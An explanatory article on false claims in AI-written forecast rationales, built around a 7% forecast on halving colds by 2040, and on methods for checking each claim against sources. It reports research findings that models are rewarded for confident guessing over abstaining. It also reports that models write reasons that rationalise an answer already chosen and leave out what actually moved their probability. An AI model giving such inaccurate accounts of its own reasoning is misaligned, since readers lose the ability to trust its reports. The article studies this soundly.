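# Hallucination in forecasts written by language models: checking claims against sources, and what it means to find no errors

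## Which parts of a forecast can be checked today?

In this field, a forecast is a probability attached to an event whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as a 30% chance that a country holds an early election this year. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that "superforecasters", the best in the field, looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. In recent years developers have built forecasters out of large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a system takes a question, usually searches the web, and returns a probability with a rationale, the written reasons for the number.

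The newsletter *Telling the Future* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, points out that decision makers can do little with a bare probability; they also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, an essay from the startup FutureSearch, argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often more valuable than the final number. Both writers have a commercial interest in systems that write reasons, but the point seems right. However, reasons contain factual claims, and language models sometimes produce false ones.

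### A forecast about colds in 2040

In July 2026 Scott Alexander published a forecast of this kind in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Philanthropists had recently launched Intercept, a $500 million fund to reduce, and eventually eliminate, respiratory infections such as colds and flu. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. The system is a language model inside a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and subagents. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. The system returned a probability of 7%, a rationale in four points and a list of 212 sources.

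The system's four points were roughly these. First, more than 200 viruses cause colds, 50 years of vaccine work have failed, and infections with rhinoviruses (a large group of cold viruses) fell only modestly during the COVID lockdowns. Second, commercial products are 5 to 7 or more years away on Intercept's own roadmap, and its budget is probably too small. Third, people may not bother with regular nasal sprays against a mild illness, while air-cleaning equipment is expensive to fit and the evidence for it is mixed. Fourth, the United States does not routinely count colds, so a halving would be hard to demonstrate even if it occurred. The system presented these as a "conjunctive chain", meaning that every requirement has to succeed at once.

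Alexander then put the question to Preseen's system, which gave 8.8%, and to a human superforecaster, who gave 5 to 10% depending on how she read the wording. These similar answers offer some reassurance about the number but very little about the reasons, since forecasters can reach similar probabilities from different facts or from the same mistaken one.

### What could show each part wrong

The rationale contains several kinds of statement, some of which can be checked sooner than others.

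| Part | Example from the 2040 forecast | What could show it wrong | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise: a claim about the past or present on which the forecast rests | The US has no routine population-wide surveillance of colds | A source that documents such surveillance | Today |
| Base rate: how often events of some kind have happened | Fifty years of cold-vaccine efforts have failed | A success missing from the count, or a better class of comparison | Today for the count; the class remains a judgement |
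| Inference: a step from premises to a conclusion | The timetable leaves little room for mass deployment by 2040 | A gap in the reasoning, even if the premises are true | Today |
| Prediction: a claim about the future | Few people will use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness | Uptake figures, once a product is on sale | Probably the 2030s |
| Final probability | 7% | No single outcome; only a long run of comparable forecasts | From 2040 |

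Premises make up most of the text. The point about biology alone contains at least six atomic claims (single assertions that a reader can check separately): the number of viruses, the number of rhinovirus serotypes, the failed vaccine work, what experts expected in late 2025, the modest fall during lockdowns, and the immediate rebound.

Some premises look like predictions. The statement that Intercept's roadmap projects commercial products in 5 to 7 or more years is a claim about a document, and anyone can check it today against the launch post, *Ending respiratory infections*. Statements about what experts expected in late 2025 can also be checked now. If a cold vaccine appeared in 2028, the experts would have been wrong, but it would still be true that they did not expect one. The claim that compliance with nasal sprays "is expected to be low" is harder to classify because it is unclear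 who expects this. It is a premise and needs a source if it reports somebody's published view, but a prediction if it is the system's own guess.

A premise should also be judged against the state of the world, and of the evidence, on the day of the forecast. The rationale cites a 2025 randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet light, which kills airborne viruses, as having found no significant reduction in infections. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that fits this description, though only its main outcome supports the claim. Another trial, in 12 French nursing homes, was due to finish its second winter in April 2026, according to the protocol *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*. A clear result from that trial could make the description "mixed evidence"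 out of date within a year or so, but would not make it an error in a forecast from July 2026.

The 50 years of failed vaccine work is the closest thing to a base rate in the published rationale. The number of years can be checked as a fact, but whether vaccines are the right comparison is a matter of judgment. Intercept also plans to back antiviral drugs, nasal barriers, drugs that put the immune system on alert, and air cleaning, and the record of cold vaccines is less relevant to those.

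Inferences deserve more attention than they usually get, because a reader can often test them without new information. For example, Intercept's timetable puts commercial sale 5 to 7 years "or more" away. The rationale concludes that this leaves little room for Phase 3 trials (the large, late trials of whether a product works), approval by the Food and Drug Administration and mass deployment by 2040. But a drug ordinarily goes on sale only after Phase 3 and approval, so the 5 to 7 years already include both, and a product launched in 2033 would still have seven years to spread. The rationale seems to count the same steps twice. The "or more" may support part of the argument, since nobody knows how much longer the work will take, but the conclusion does not follow as written.

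A reader cannot recalculate the joint probability of the four requirements in the chain, because the published summary doesn't give a probability for each one. Modest changes in those probabilities matter. If the requirements are independent, raising the chance of each from 51% to 60% nearly doubles the joint probability, from about 7% (0.51⁴) to 13%. It is also unclear whether the requirement about measurement belongs in the chain, since colds could halve without anyone being able to prove it.

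The predictions can be checked at different times. Intercept expects its first group of projects to produce data from Phase 2 trials, the mid-sized trials before Phase 3, in three to four years, around 2030. Other relevant trials are nearer. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Clinical Trial* describes a study of INNA-051, a weekly nasal spray that primes the body's early defences against many viruses. None of these results would settle the 2040 question, but each would bear on one of the reasons for the 7%.

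A single outcome won't show whether 7% was the right probability. Events given a 7% chance should happen about 7 times in 100, so the forecast could be sound even if colds do halve, and if they don't, 2% or 15% would look as sensible as 7%. There is also some doubt about what the number refers to. Astral Codex Ten describes the question once as the rate of colds and once as US respiratory infections, which include flu, and notes elsewhere that "halving colds" could mean the number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a year. The rationale ends by calling the goal an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", but the published text doesn't make clear whether the 7% includes the chance of such acceleration. Readers can see ambiguities like these today, and a forecaster can fix them.

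### Errors of fact and failed predictions

For judging forecasts, the most useful definition of a hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) use the word in much this way in *Hallucination to Truth*, for text that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect. This usage is far from universal. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the definition has shifted as models have moved from specific tasks to open-ended writing, and the choice of definition determines what a test measures.

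Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the statement with. The literature distinguishes factuality, which is correspondence with the real world, from faithfulness, which *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines as consistency with a given source. A claim in a rationale can be factually wrong or unfaithful, and it can be unfaithful in two ways.

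Researchers call a claim that contradicts its source an intrinsic hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary saying that the FDA rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the FDA approved it in 2019. In the forecast about colds, the equivalent would be a rationale that cited Intercept's launch post but gave the size of the fund as $50 million.

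A claim may instead be absent from its source. If the summary of the Ebola article adds that China has begun testing a COVID-19 vaccine, the article neither supports nor refutes the addition. This is usually called an extrinsic hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out that such additions are often accurate. A rationale would have the same defect if it cited the launch post for the claim that Intercept had already chosen its first drug candidate, though the claim might be true.

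Finally, a claim may be false even when it matches its source, as when a model accurately copies a wrong figure from a web page. A true claim can also contradict its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and a model that answers "Paris" when asked where the Games took place according to the document.

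Bang and colleagues would reserve "hallucination" for conflicts with the model's input or its training data, and treat factuality as a separate problem. By their definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. The distinction makes sense for someone repairing the model, because the remedies differ, but it is less useful to a reader of forecasts. A rationale that describes last year's situation as today's has a false premise, and it misleads the reader equally whether the model relied on old training data or made the claim up.

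Comparing claims with sources still matters because readers learn about the world through sources. Grounding a claim means tying it to a source that supports it. A claim is unsupported if no adequate evidence for it has been found. It may still be true, so a reader who calls it a hallucination asserts more than they know. A list of 212 sources at the end of a forecast does not by itself ground any claim, because the reader still has to find out which source is meant to support each claim and whether it does.

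A failed prediction differs from all of these. When the system gave its 7%, there was no fact about colds in 2040 that could make the number right or wrong. The same is true of a prediction stated without a probability. If a model writes that Phase 3 trials of a broad antiviral spray will begin in 2031 and they don't, it has made a bad forecast. Writing that such trials began in 2024 when they did not is a hallucination, and a reader could have discovered the error the day it was written. Counting failed predictions as hallucinations would mean that every forecaster sometimes fabricates, even one who gives the right odds.

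Conversely, a false premise is an error however things turn out. Suppose the 7% had rested on a trial that never took place, and colds are as common as ever in 2040. The forecast would look good, but its rationale would still contain a false claim. A donor who read that rationale in 2026 might have withdrawn money from air cleaning because of it.

### What forecasting contests measure

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) over all the questions a forecaster has answered. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If US respiratory infections do not halve by 2040, the 7% forecast will score (0.07 − 0)² = 0.0049; if they do, it will score (0.07 − 1)² = 0.8649. Preseen's 8.8% would score 0.0077 in the first case, so the two systems'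 scores will differ little on a single outcome.

By measures like this one, AI forecasters have become very good. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models for probabilities on events whose outcomes are still unknown. According to Epoch AI, it draws some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of, for example, economic statistics or share prices. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still found superforecasters ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, a test of the hypothesis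 of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which is no good reason to reject equality but does not show it either.

The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises the same objection and adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and updated their predictions very little, although discussion and revision are essential to how they normally forecast. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but its complaint about the baseline is fair.

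In its spring 2026 tournament, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 fresh questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, down from about 20 a year earlier, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. On September 5th, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. The two results are compatible because anyone can enter the Cup, so its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that nobody yet knows how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions.

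All these contests score probabilities. Metaculus (2026) lists accuracy, calibration and discrimination as the qualities its benchmark evaluates, and doesn't list whether the rationale is true. Calibration means that events given a 7% chance happen about 7% of the time, and discrimination means that events which happen get higher probabilities than events which do not. Metaculus prompts its own bots to describe the status quo, sketch a scenario for each answer and write a rationale before they state a probability, but it scores only the probability. A bot could therefore cite a trial that never took place and lose no points for it.

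The contests are also short. A question resolves when its outcome is known, and a forecast's horizon is the time from making it until then. Questions in the spring tournament resolved between January and May 2026, and the Cup runs for about four months. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the ForecastBench questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons. The forecast about colds has a horizon of 14 years, about forty times as long as the Cup's. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting startup, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to test this rigorously.

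## Why do language models get facts wrong when they forecast, and does it spoil the forecast?

False premises in a forecast can come from how developers train language models, what the models retain, and what a forecaster's instructions require. Each cause tends to affect a different kind of claim. It is harder to establish whether the errors make the probability worse, because a model's written reasons may have little to do with how it arrived at the number.

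### Training that rewards a guess

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining the model learns to imitate a very large body of text, and during post-training developers adjust it to answer questions usefully and correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes some false statements almost unavoidable and that the usual post-training methods reward models for continuing to make them.

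Their argument about pretraining starts from an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors. A model that does badly on this test will also make errors when it writes, since writing a true sentence means avoiding all the false ones that look equally good. Kalai and colleagues prove the following bound:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

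Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the pretrained model is, which they argue is usually small. For birthdays the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A birthday also can't be inferred from other facts, so a model that has never seen it can do no better than chance. An earlier result, which the bound extends, implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The calculation assumes that the training text contains no errors, so real error rates may well be higher.

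A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". However, most of the tests developers use to measure progress give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer can therefore expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, the expected score for the same guess would be 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, and a less confident model would score better by abstaining. The usual scoring also favours specific answers, since "September 30" may win a point where "sometime in autumn" would not. In May 2025 DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

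This explanation suggests that models are most likely to get details wrong when few texts mention them and nobody could work them out from other facts. Thousands of web pages mention that more than 200 viruses cause colds. The exact result of one trial of ultraviolet lamps in care homes may appear on only a handful, and a wrong version would look just as plausible.

Probability forecasts don't reward bluffing in the same way. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. An unsure forecaster therefore does best by stating a middling probability. But the contests don't score the rationale, so a bluff there doesn't worsen the forecaster's score.

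Training on final answers may even make a model's premises less accurate. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six small open models on trivia and reading-comprehension questions, rewarding correct answers regardless of the reasoning before them. They then collected false statements from reasoning that had ended in a correct answer, and tested with multiple-choice questions whether the models had become more likely to pick them. Recall of these statements rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. The rise was about as large for statements that the model had retracted within the same reasoning.

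The effect is modest, and picking a false option in a quiz is not the same as writing it unprompted, but the effect may still matter for forecasting models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasting models that the company Eternis trained in a similar way, with rewards based on automatically checked outcomes. Such training could also reinforce a false premise in a rationale that happened to end in the right forecast, though neither study tested this.

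Atmakuru and Goyal also give a recent error rate for long factual text. About 27% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false fact, depending on the model and the material. The models had at most 30 billion parameters and were answering from memory, and the rate includes statements they later retracted, so we can't infer much from it about a finished rationale from a frontier model with web search. A far lower rate would still be a concern, because errors add up over a long report.

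### How well one model remembered the economy

Many premises in economic forecasts are official figures, so researchers can check a model's memory of them against the record. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve Board working paper, did this for one model, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no web search and whose training data ended in April 2024. That model is now more than two years old and far behind current ones, so the size of its errors is out of date, but the pattern is still useful.

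Crane and colleagues asked for quarterly figures going back to the 1940s, put each question ten times and averaged the answers. The typical errors (root mean squared errors, in percentage points) were these for two of the decades:

| Figure | 1950s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.46 | 0.15 |
| GDP growth, annualised | 3.68 | 1.07 |
| Growth of industrial production, annualised | 13.45 | 2.60 |

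Crane and colleagues warn that the larger errors for the 1950s may reflect a more volatile economy rather than a shortage of old text, since a model that remembered only a smoothed version of events would make larger errors in a volatile decade. The difference between the rows seems more informative. The model recalled slow-moving figures such as unemployment very well, but it missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP and industrial production. The answer to a question about whether growth will exceed 2% next quarter often depends on differences smaller than one percentage point, so an error of the usual size could matter a great deal.

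Statistical offices also revise GDP for years after they first publish it, and the model mixed up the versions. When Crane and colleagues asked for the fully revised figure, the mixture that best fit the model's answers gave 59% weight to the revised figure and 41% to the first published one. When they asked for the first published figure, that figure got 66% and the revised one 34%. A premise based on such an answer can be close to both published figures without matching either.

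Language models can also get release dates wrong. For each day in a 60-week period from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked a model which month's figure was the latest available for each of 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of the model's answers for at least one indicator named a figure that had not yet been published. Such errors were rare for any single indicator (below 7% of days for consumer prices and lower for the rest), but they fell on different days. Some were quite reasonable. For example, the US employment report for December 2014 came out unusually late, on January 9th, and the model placed it a week earlier, when it would normally have appeared.

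The model more often made the opposite error, citing an old figure when a newer one was available. Prompting it to name a new release whenever it was at least 51% sure improved accuracy for construction spending but worsened it for consumer prices. Such instructions seem to replace one error with the other without improving the model's memory of the dates.

### Events after the cutoff, and prompts that demand an answer

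A model without search has no direct information about events after its training cutoff, and it has less information about the period just before it. In the Federal Reserve study, errors roughly doubled for most of the figures over the year leading up to the cutoff, although the samples were small. One plausible reason is that books and academic papers appear months or years after the first news reports. This is unfortunate for forecasting, because forecasts usually start from the status quo, and the most recent year is the best guide to it.

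When Crane and colleagues asked the model for figures past its training cutoff, up to 2027, it supplied them. Its longer answers showed that it was forecasting, but the single number extracted from each answer looked like any other. A premise such as "unemployment stands at 4.2%" could be a remembered figure or an extrapolation from two years earlier, and a reader could not tell which from the wording.

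The prompts contributed to this. Crane and colleagues report that their first attempts produced many ranges and failures to answer, so they told the model always to give an estimate and never a range. This was sensible for a study that needed numbers to compare, but it prevented some answers that would have shown uncertainty. Without that instruction, some of the errors in the table might have been answers such as "between 2 and 3%".

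Forecasting prompts also require the model to give reasons. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) ask the model for a few reasons why the answer might be no, then a few why it might be yes, and have it rate the strength of each. Human forecasters use the same exercise to avoid one-sided thinking. But a model with only one good reason on each side still has to write a few, and nothing in the prompt suggests that it may stop at one. Karkar and Chopra did not measure how many false premises this adds.

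The causes overlap, but each threatens some kinds of premise more than others. The forecast about colds gives an example of each, showing where a model that relied on memory would be most likely to go wrong:

| Cause | Premises most at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that reward guessing | Details that few texts mention | The result of a small trial of ultraviolet light |
| Coarse memory | Exact figures, dates and the order of events | How far rhinovirus infections fell during lockdowns |
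| The training cutoff | The status quo and recent changes to it | Intercept's budget and timetable |
| Prompts that demand a number and reasons | Estimates stated as facts, and reasons added to fill a list | The claim that compliance "is expected to be low" |

Search can help most with the third of these causes, but it does not remove the others.

### Do wrong memories go with worse forecasts?

A single false premise can undo the gains from many good forecasts. In *User Says*, a developer reports that their forecasting bot once misreported a number from the internet, and that the resulting prediction wiped out the gains from 16 modestly correct ones. The Brier score, where lower is better, shows how this can happen. If an error moves a forecast from 10% to 90% and the event does not occur, the score for that question rises from 0.01 to 0.81. Moving from 30% to 20% on an event that does not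 occur improves the score by only 0.05, so it takes 16 such improvements to make up the loss. However, this is one anecdote, and people remember the errors that led to large losses.

*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find a general pattern. It tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all without search, on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as a rough probability. The questions covered nine fields, including elections, climate, entertainment and company news, and came from 1,300 markets that had resolved in 2023 and 2024 and 1,350 open markets due to close between September 2026 and January 2030.

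For each resolved market, the prompt asked whether the model remembered the event, what the outcome was, and which facts supported that memory. The prompt also told the model not to invent details, and the models declined to recall an outcome for roughly 21% to 33% of events. Bhaskara and colleagues graded the remaining answers on a simple scale:

- 0 if the model recalled the wrong outcome
- 0.5 if the outcome was right but the reasoning or evidence contained clear factual errors
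- 1 if the outcome was right and the facts were too

A program compared the outcomes, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with web search, checked the supporting facts. Its instructions were to pass a claim when in doubt, so some answers graded 1 probably should have received 0.5.

Bhaskara and colleagues then asked whether bad memories of similar events go with bad probabilities. For each market they found the ten most similar past markets, judged by the words in their descriptions, and counted how many of these a model had recalled wrongly, partly correctly, fully correctly or not at all. The regression compares different models on the same market, so a market that is hard for every model does not distort the result. Partly correct recall is the baseline:

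| Recall of the ten similar events | Coefficient on the Brier loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | 0.20 | 0.055 |
| No recall | 0.07 | 0.032 |
| Outcome and facts both right | 0.01 | 0.030 |

A coefficient of 0.20 means that the loss was 0.02 higher for each additional similar event, out of ten, that the model misremembered instead of recalling partly correctly. For events it did not recall at all, the increase was about a third as large. The paper doesn't report a test of the difference between the two coefficients, and the standard errors are large enough that the true gap could be narrower. As a check, Bhaskara and colleagues repeated their main analysis with shuffled events, with the least similar events and with events from other fields. None of these analyses showed the same link between good recall and lower loss, which suggests that similarity matters.

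In the third row, models that had the outcome right but some details wrong did no worse, as far as the data can show, than models that had everything right. If this holds up, misremembering the outcome of a precedent, such as recalling that a central bank cut rates when it held them, would usually harm a forecast more than getting the date wrong. In an example from Bhaskara and colleagues, a model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but placed the ceremony on September 22nd instead of the 15th.

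The study is observational, so it does not establish that poor recall causes poor forecasts. A shortage of training data about Brazilian politics, for example, could cause a model both to get past Brazilian elections wrong and to forecast the next one badly. Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge this and present recall as a diagnostic signal, although they state more boldly in their conclusion that failures of knowledge degrade forecasts.

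It is also doubtful whether the 0.20 concerns forecasts at all. The body of the paper describes the events as coming after the models' training cutoffs, but the appendix indicates that the main regression used resolved markets from 2023 and 2024, most of which closed before those cutoffs. The breakdown by type of error seems to use the same data. The probabilities would then come from models that might have remembered the answer and had been prompted to use any such memory. Part of the result may be that a model that misremembers similar events also misremembers the event in question.

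Predictions on the open markets are genuine forecasts, but the outcomes are unknown, so Bhaskara and colleagues measured how far each model's probability was from the market price. Models with better recall of similar events were somewhat closer to the price (a coefficient of −0.028 on the squared distance, p = 0.008). The relationship was not statistically significant under log loss, a second measure that penalises confident disagreement more heavily. The market price can also be wrong, particularly for events several years away, and the sample had no minimum trading volume, so a model that disagrees with a thinly traded market might be the better forecaster.

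Researchers can study the link more closely with factual questions, where the right answer is known. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each of 1,000 difficult questions 100 times, reasoning in writing but without search. A second call to the same model, with search, checked every fact in the reasoning. The final answer was correct in 41.4% of cases when all the facts were right and in 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

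Much of this gap could be due to difficulty, since models get both facts and answers wrong more often on hard questions. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and flawed reasoning about the same question, and the gap shrank but did not disappear. They plotted accuracy after flawed reasoning against accuracy after clean reasoning, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A line through the origin with a slope of 1 would mean no difference. They estimated that keeping only reasoning whose facts had all passed the check would raise accuracy on the first set from 27.9% to 31.3%.

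This is better evidence of harm than a comparison across questions, but it doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because an early mistake in the run may cause both. The questions also differ from forecasts, because a model may have the answer to a trivia question in its memory, but not the outcome of a future election.

### Rumours, shifted definitions and recent news

True information can also mislead a forecaster. Karkar and Chopra tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded, on 150 questions from prediction markets between January and July 2025. Each model answered once from memory and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning and found three ways the news turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

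One question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. A model answering from memory said no with 0.85 confidence, citing precedent and the difficulty of changing policy. After reading headlines from April and May that described such a rise as likely, it answered yes. Karkar and Chopra call this rumour overweighting. The headlines may have accurately reported what people expected, but the correct answer depended on the actual tariff.

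Another question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications in that month. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. Given those results, the model answered no because registration for the show opens earlier. Karkar and Chopra call this definition drift. Even if every fact about the trucking show was true, the model was wrong to assume the question was about it.

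The third failure is recency bias. A model was asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6050 on June 13th. It first answered no, reasoning that the index was near a level it had had trouble rising above. After reading snippets about record highs and analysts' higher targets, it changed its answer to yes, which was wrong.

Of these errors, only definition drift clearly involves a false premise. The other two are mainly bad inferences, so a rationale containing them could still pass a check of each factual claim. This limits how much forecasts would improve if models stopped hallucinating.

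Karkar and Chopra describe examples of these failures but don't count them, so it is not clear how common they are. With news added, three of the models got between three and six fewer of the 150 questions right, and GPT-5 got five more. Differences this small could be chance. The effect also varied by subject. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 40% to 68% on finance, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment, but each subject had only 25 questions.

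### Did the written reasons produce the number?

A false statement in a model's rationale may not make its forecast worse, because the model may produce the probability first and then write reasons to fit it. The false statement would make the forecast worse if the model had used it to reach the probability.

There is a good deal of evidence that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what drove its answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the difficult questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without any reasoning and 27.9% with real reasoning. The extra computation seems to help even when the words mean nothing. The content also had some effect, since giving the model the facts from its own reasoning helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

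*State over Tokens* (2025) reviews studies in which models' written reasoning left out factors that had affected the answer, and others in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered accurately. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions whose outcomes they might already know. Models trained for extended reasoning were worst at behaving as if they did not know the outcomes, although their written reasoning looked the cleanest. The paper suggests that such training teaches models to rationalise predictions. Forecast reasoning is also harder to check than a mathematical derivation, where a reader can check each step, because a forecast has no single correct path to compare it with.

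Sarfati and colleagues tested the Eternis forecasting models, which have 8 and 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, they made the larger model answer without reasoning first. On 67% of questions in the main test set, this immediate answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. Its stated confidence with and without reasoning was also closely correlated (a rank correlation of 0.90), and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. So for most questions, a false sentence in the reasoning came too late to have produced the answer.

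In another experiment, they removed news articles from the smaller model's prompt, one at a time. Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the rationale changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. The article had influenced the probability, but a reader comparing the two rationales would have seen no sign of it.

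False information can still make forecasts worse. Sarfati and colleagues also inserted a misleading article, written by another model, into the prompts for 489 questions. On 81% of them, the forecaster shifted its forecast towards the article and openly cited it. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions. Its forecasts got worse even though it was fairly transparent about the article's influence.

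Whether a false claim spoils the forecast seems to depend mainly on whether it came before or after the model settled on a probability. A false claim in the prompt, or in what the model remembers about the subject, can distort the probability even if the written reasons played no part in producing it. If the model invents a trial while justifying a probability it has already settled on, the invention misleads the reader but does not change the forecast. The written reasons alone do not show which has happened.

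The evidence for early commitment also comes from small models that received all their articles at once and answered in a single pass. In a system with subagents, like FutureSearch's, text written in one step can become evidence for another. A subagent's false summary of a trial would act more like the misleading article than like a justification written after the model had settled on its forecast, so I would expect it to affect the final number more often. The experiments with the Eternis models don't test this.

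This matters for anyone who finds a false premise in a forecast and wants to correct the probability. Suppose the model supported its 7% for colds with a failed trial that never took place. If that claim influenced the number, removing it should raise the probability. If the model added the claim afterwards, the 7% should stay where it is, and raising it would introduce a new error. The reader can find out which happened by removing the claim and running the forecast again.

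## How can each claim be checked against sources?

The usual way to find false premises in a forecast's rationale is to split the rationale into atomic claims, look for evidence on each one, and report the share that the evidence supports. This method comes from two papers, FActScore (Sewon Min and colleagues, 2023) and SAFE (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024).

FActScore tests models on short biographies. Its data covers 601 people, each with a Wikipedia page that serves as the reference, according to *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). According to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), SAFE sends a series of queries to Google Search and judges each claim from the snippets returned, rather than from a fixed reference. This suits forecasts better, since no single page covers topics as different as rhinoviruses and the budget of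 a new fund.

If a rationale contains 20 checkable claims and the evidence supports 17 of them, it scores 17/20, or 85%. This score depends heavily on what counts as one claim and what counts as support.

### Turning a rationale into a list of claims

One sentence in the forecast about colds says that air-cleaning equipment is expensive to fit and has mixed evidence behind it, and cites a trial. A first attempt at splitting it might give these claims:

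1. Fitting air-cleaning equipment to existing buildings is expensive.
2. The evidence on air cleaning is mixed.
3. A randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet light appeared in 2025.
4. It found no significant reduction in infections.

A checker can't search for the fourth claim as written, because "it" refers to the trial in the line above. The claim has to make sense alone: "A 2025 randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant reduction in infections." But this version includes the third claim, so a checker that keeps both will count the trial's existence twice.

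*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the same text gets a different score when a model splits it into a different number of claims. If only the fourth claim above were wrong, the sentence would score 75% as four claims and 0% as one. Splitting can also change a claim's meaning, so that the pieces are true even though the original was not. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by judging whole sentences. A sentence fails if any part of it fails, so long sentences are more likely to fail than short ones. Two forecasters' scores are therefore comparable only if the same procedure split both rationales.

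Current models seem to split simple text into claims well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers and found only one that misstated the original. Another 13 (3.2%) were accurate but did not make sense on their own. The answers were biographies and texts about science and geography, which probably contain fewer qualifications than a forecast.

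The next step is to set aside predictions and inferences, leaving only claims about the past or present. A source can confirm Intercept's timetable, but not the rationale's inference that the timetable leaves little room for trials and approval. A checker that searched for both would probably find no source for the inference and lower the system's score. VeriScore, a later method related to SAFE, checks only the claims it classifies as verifiable.

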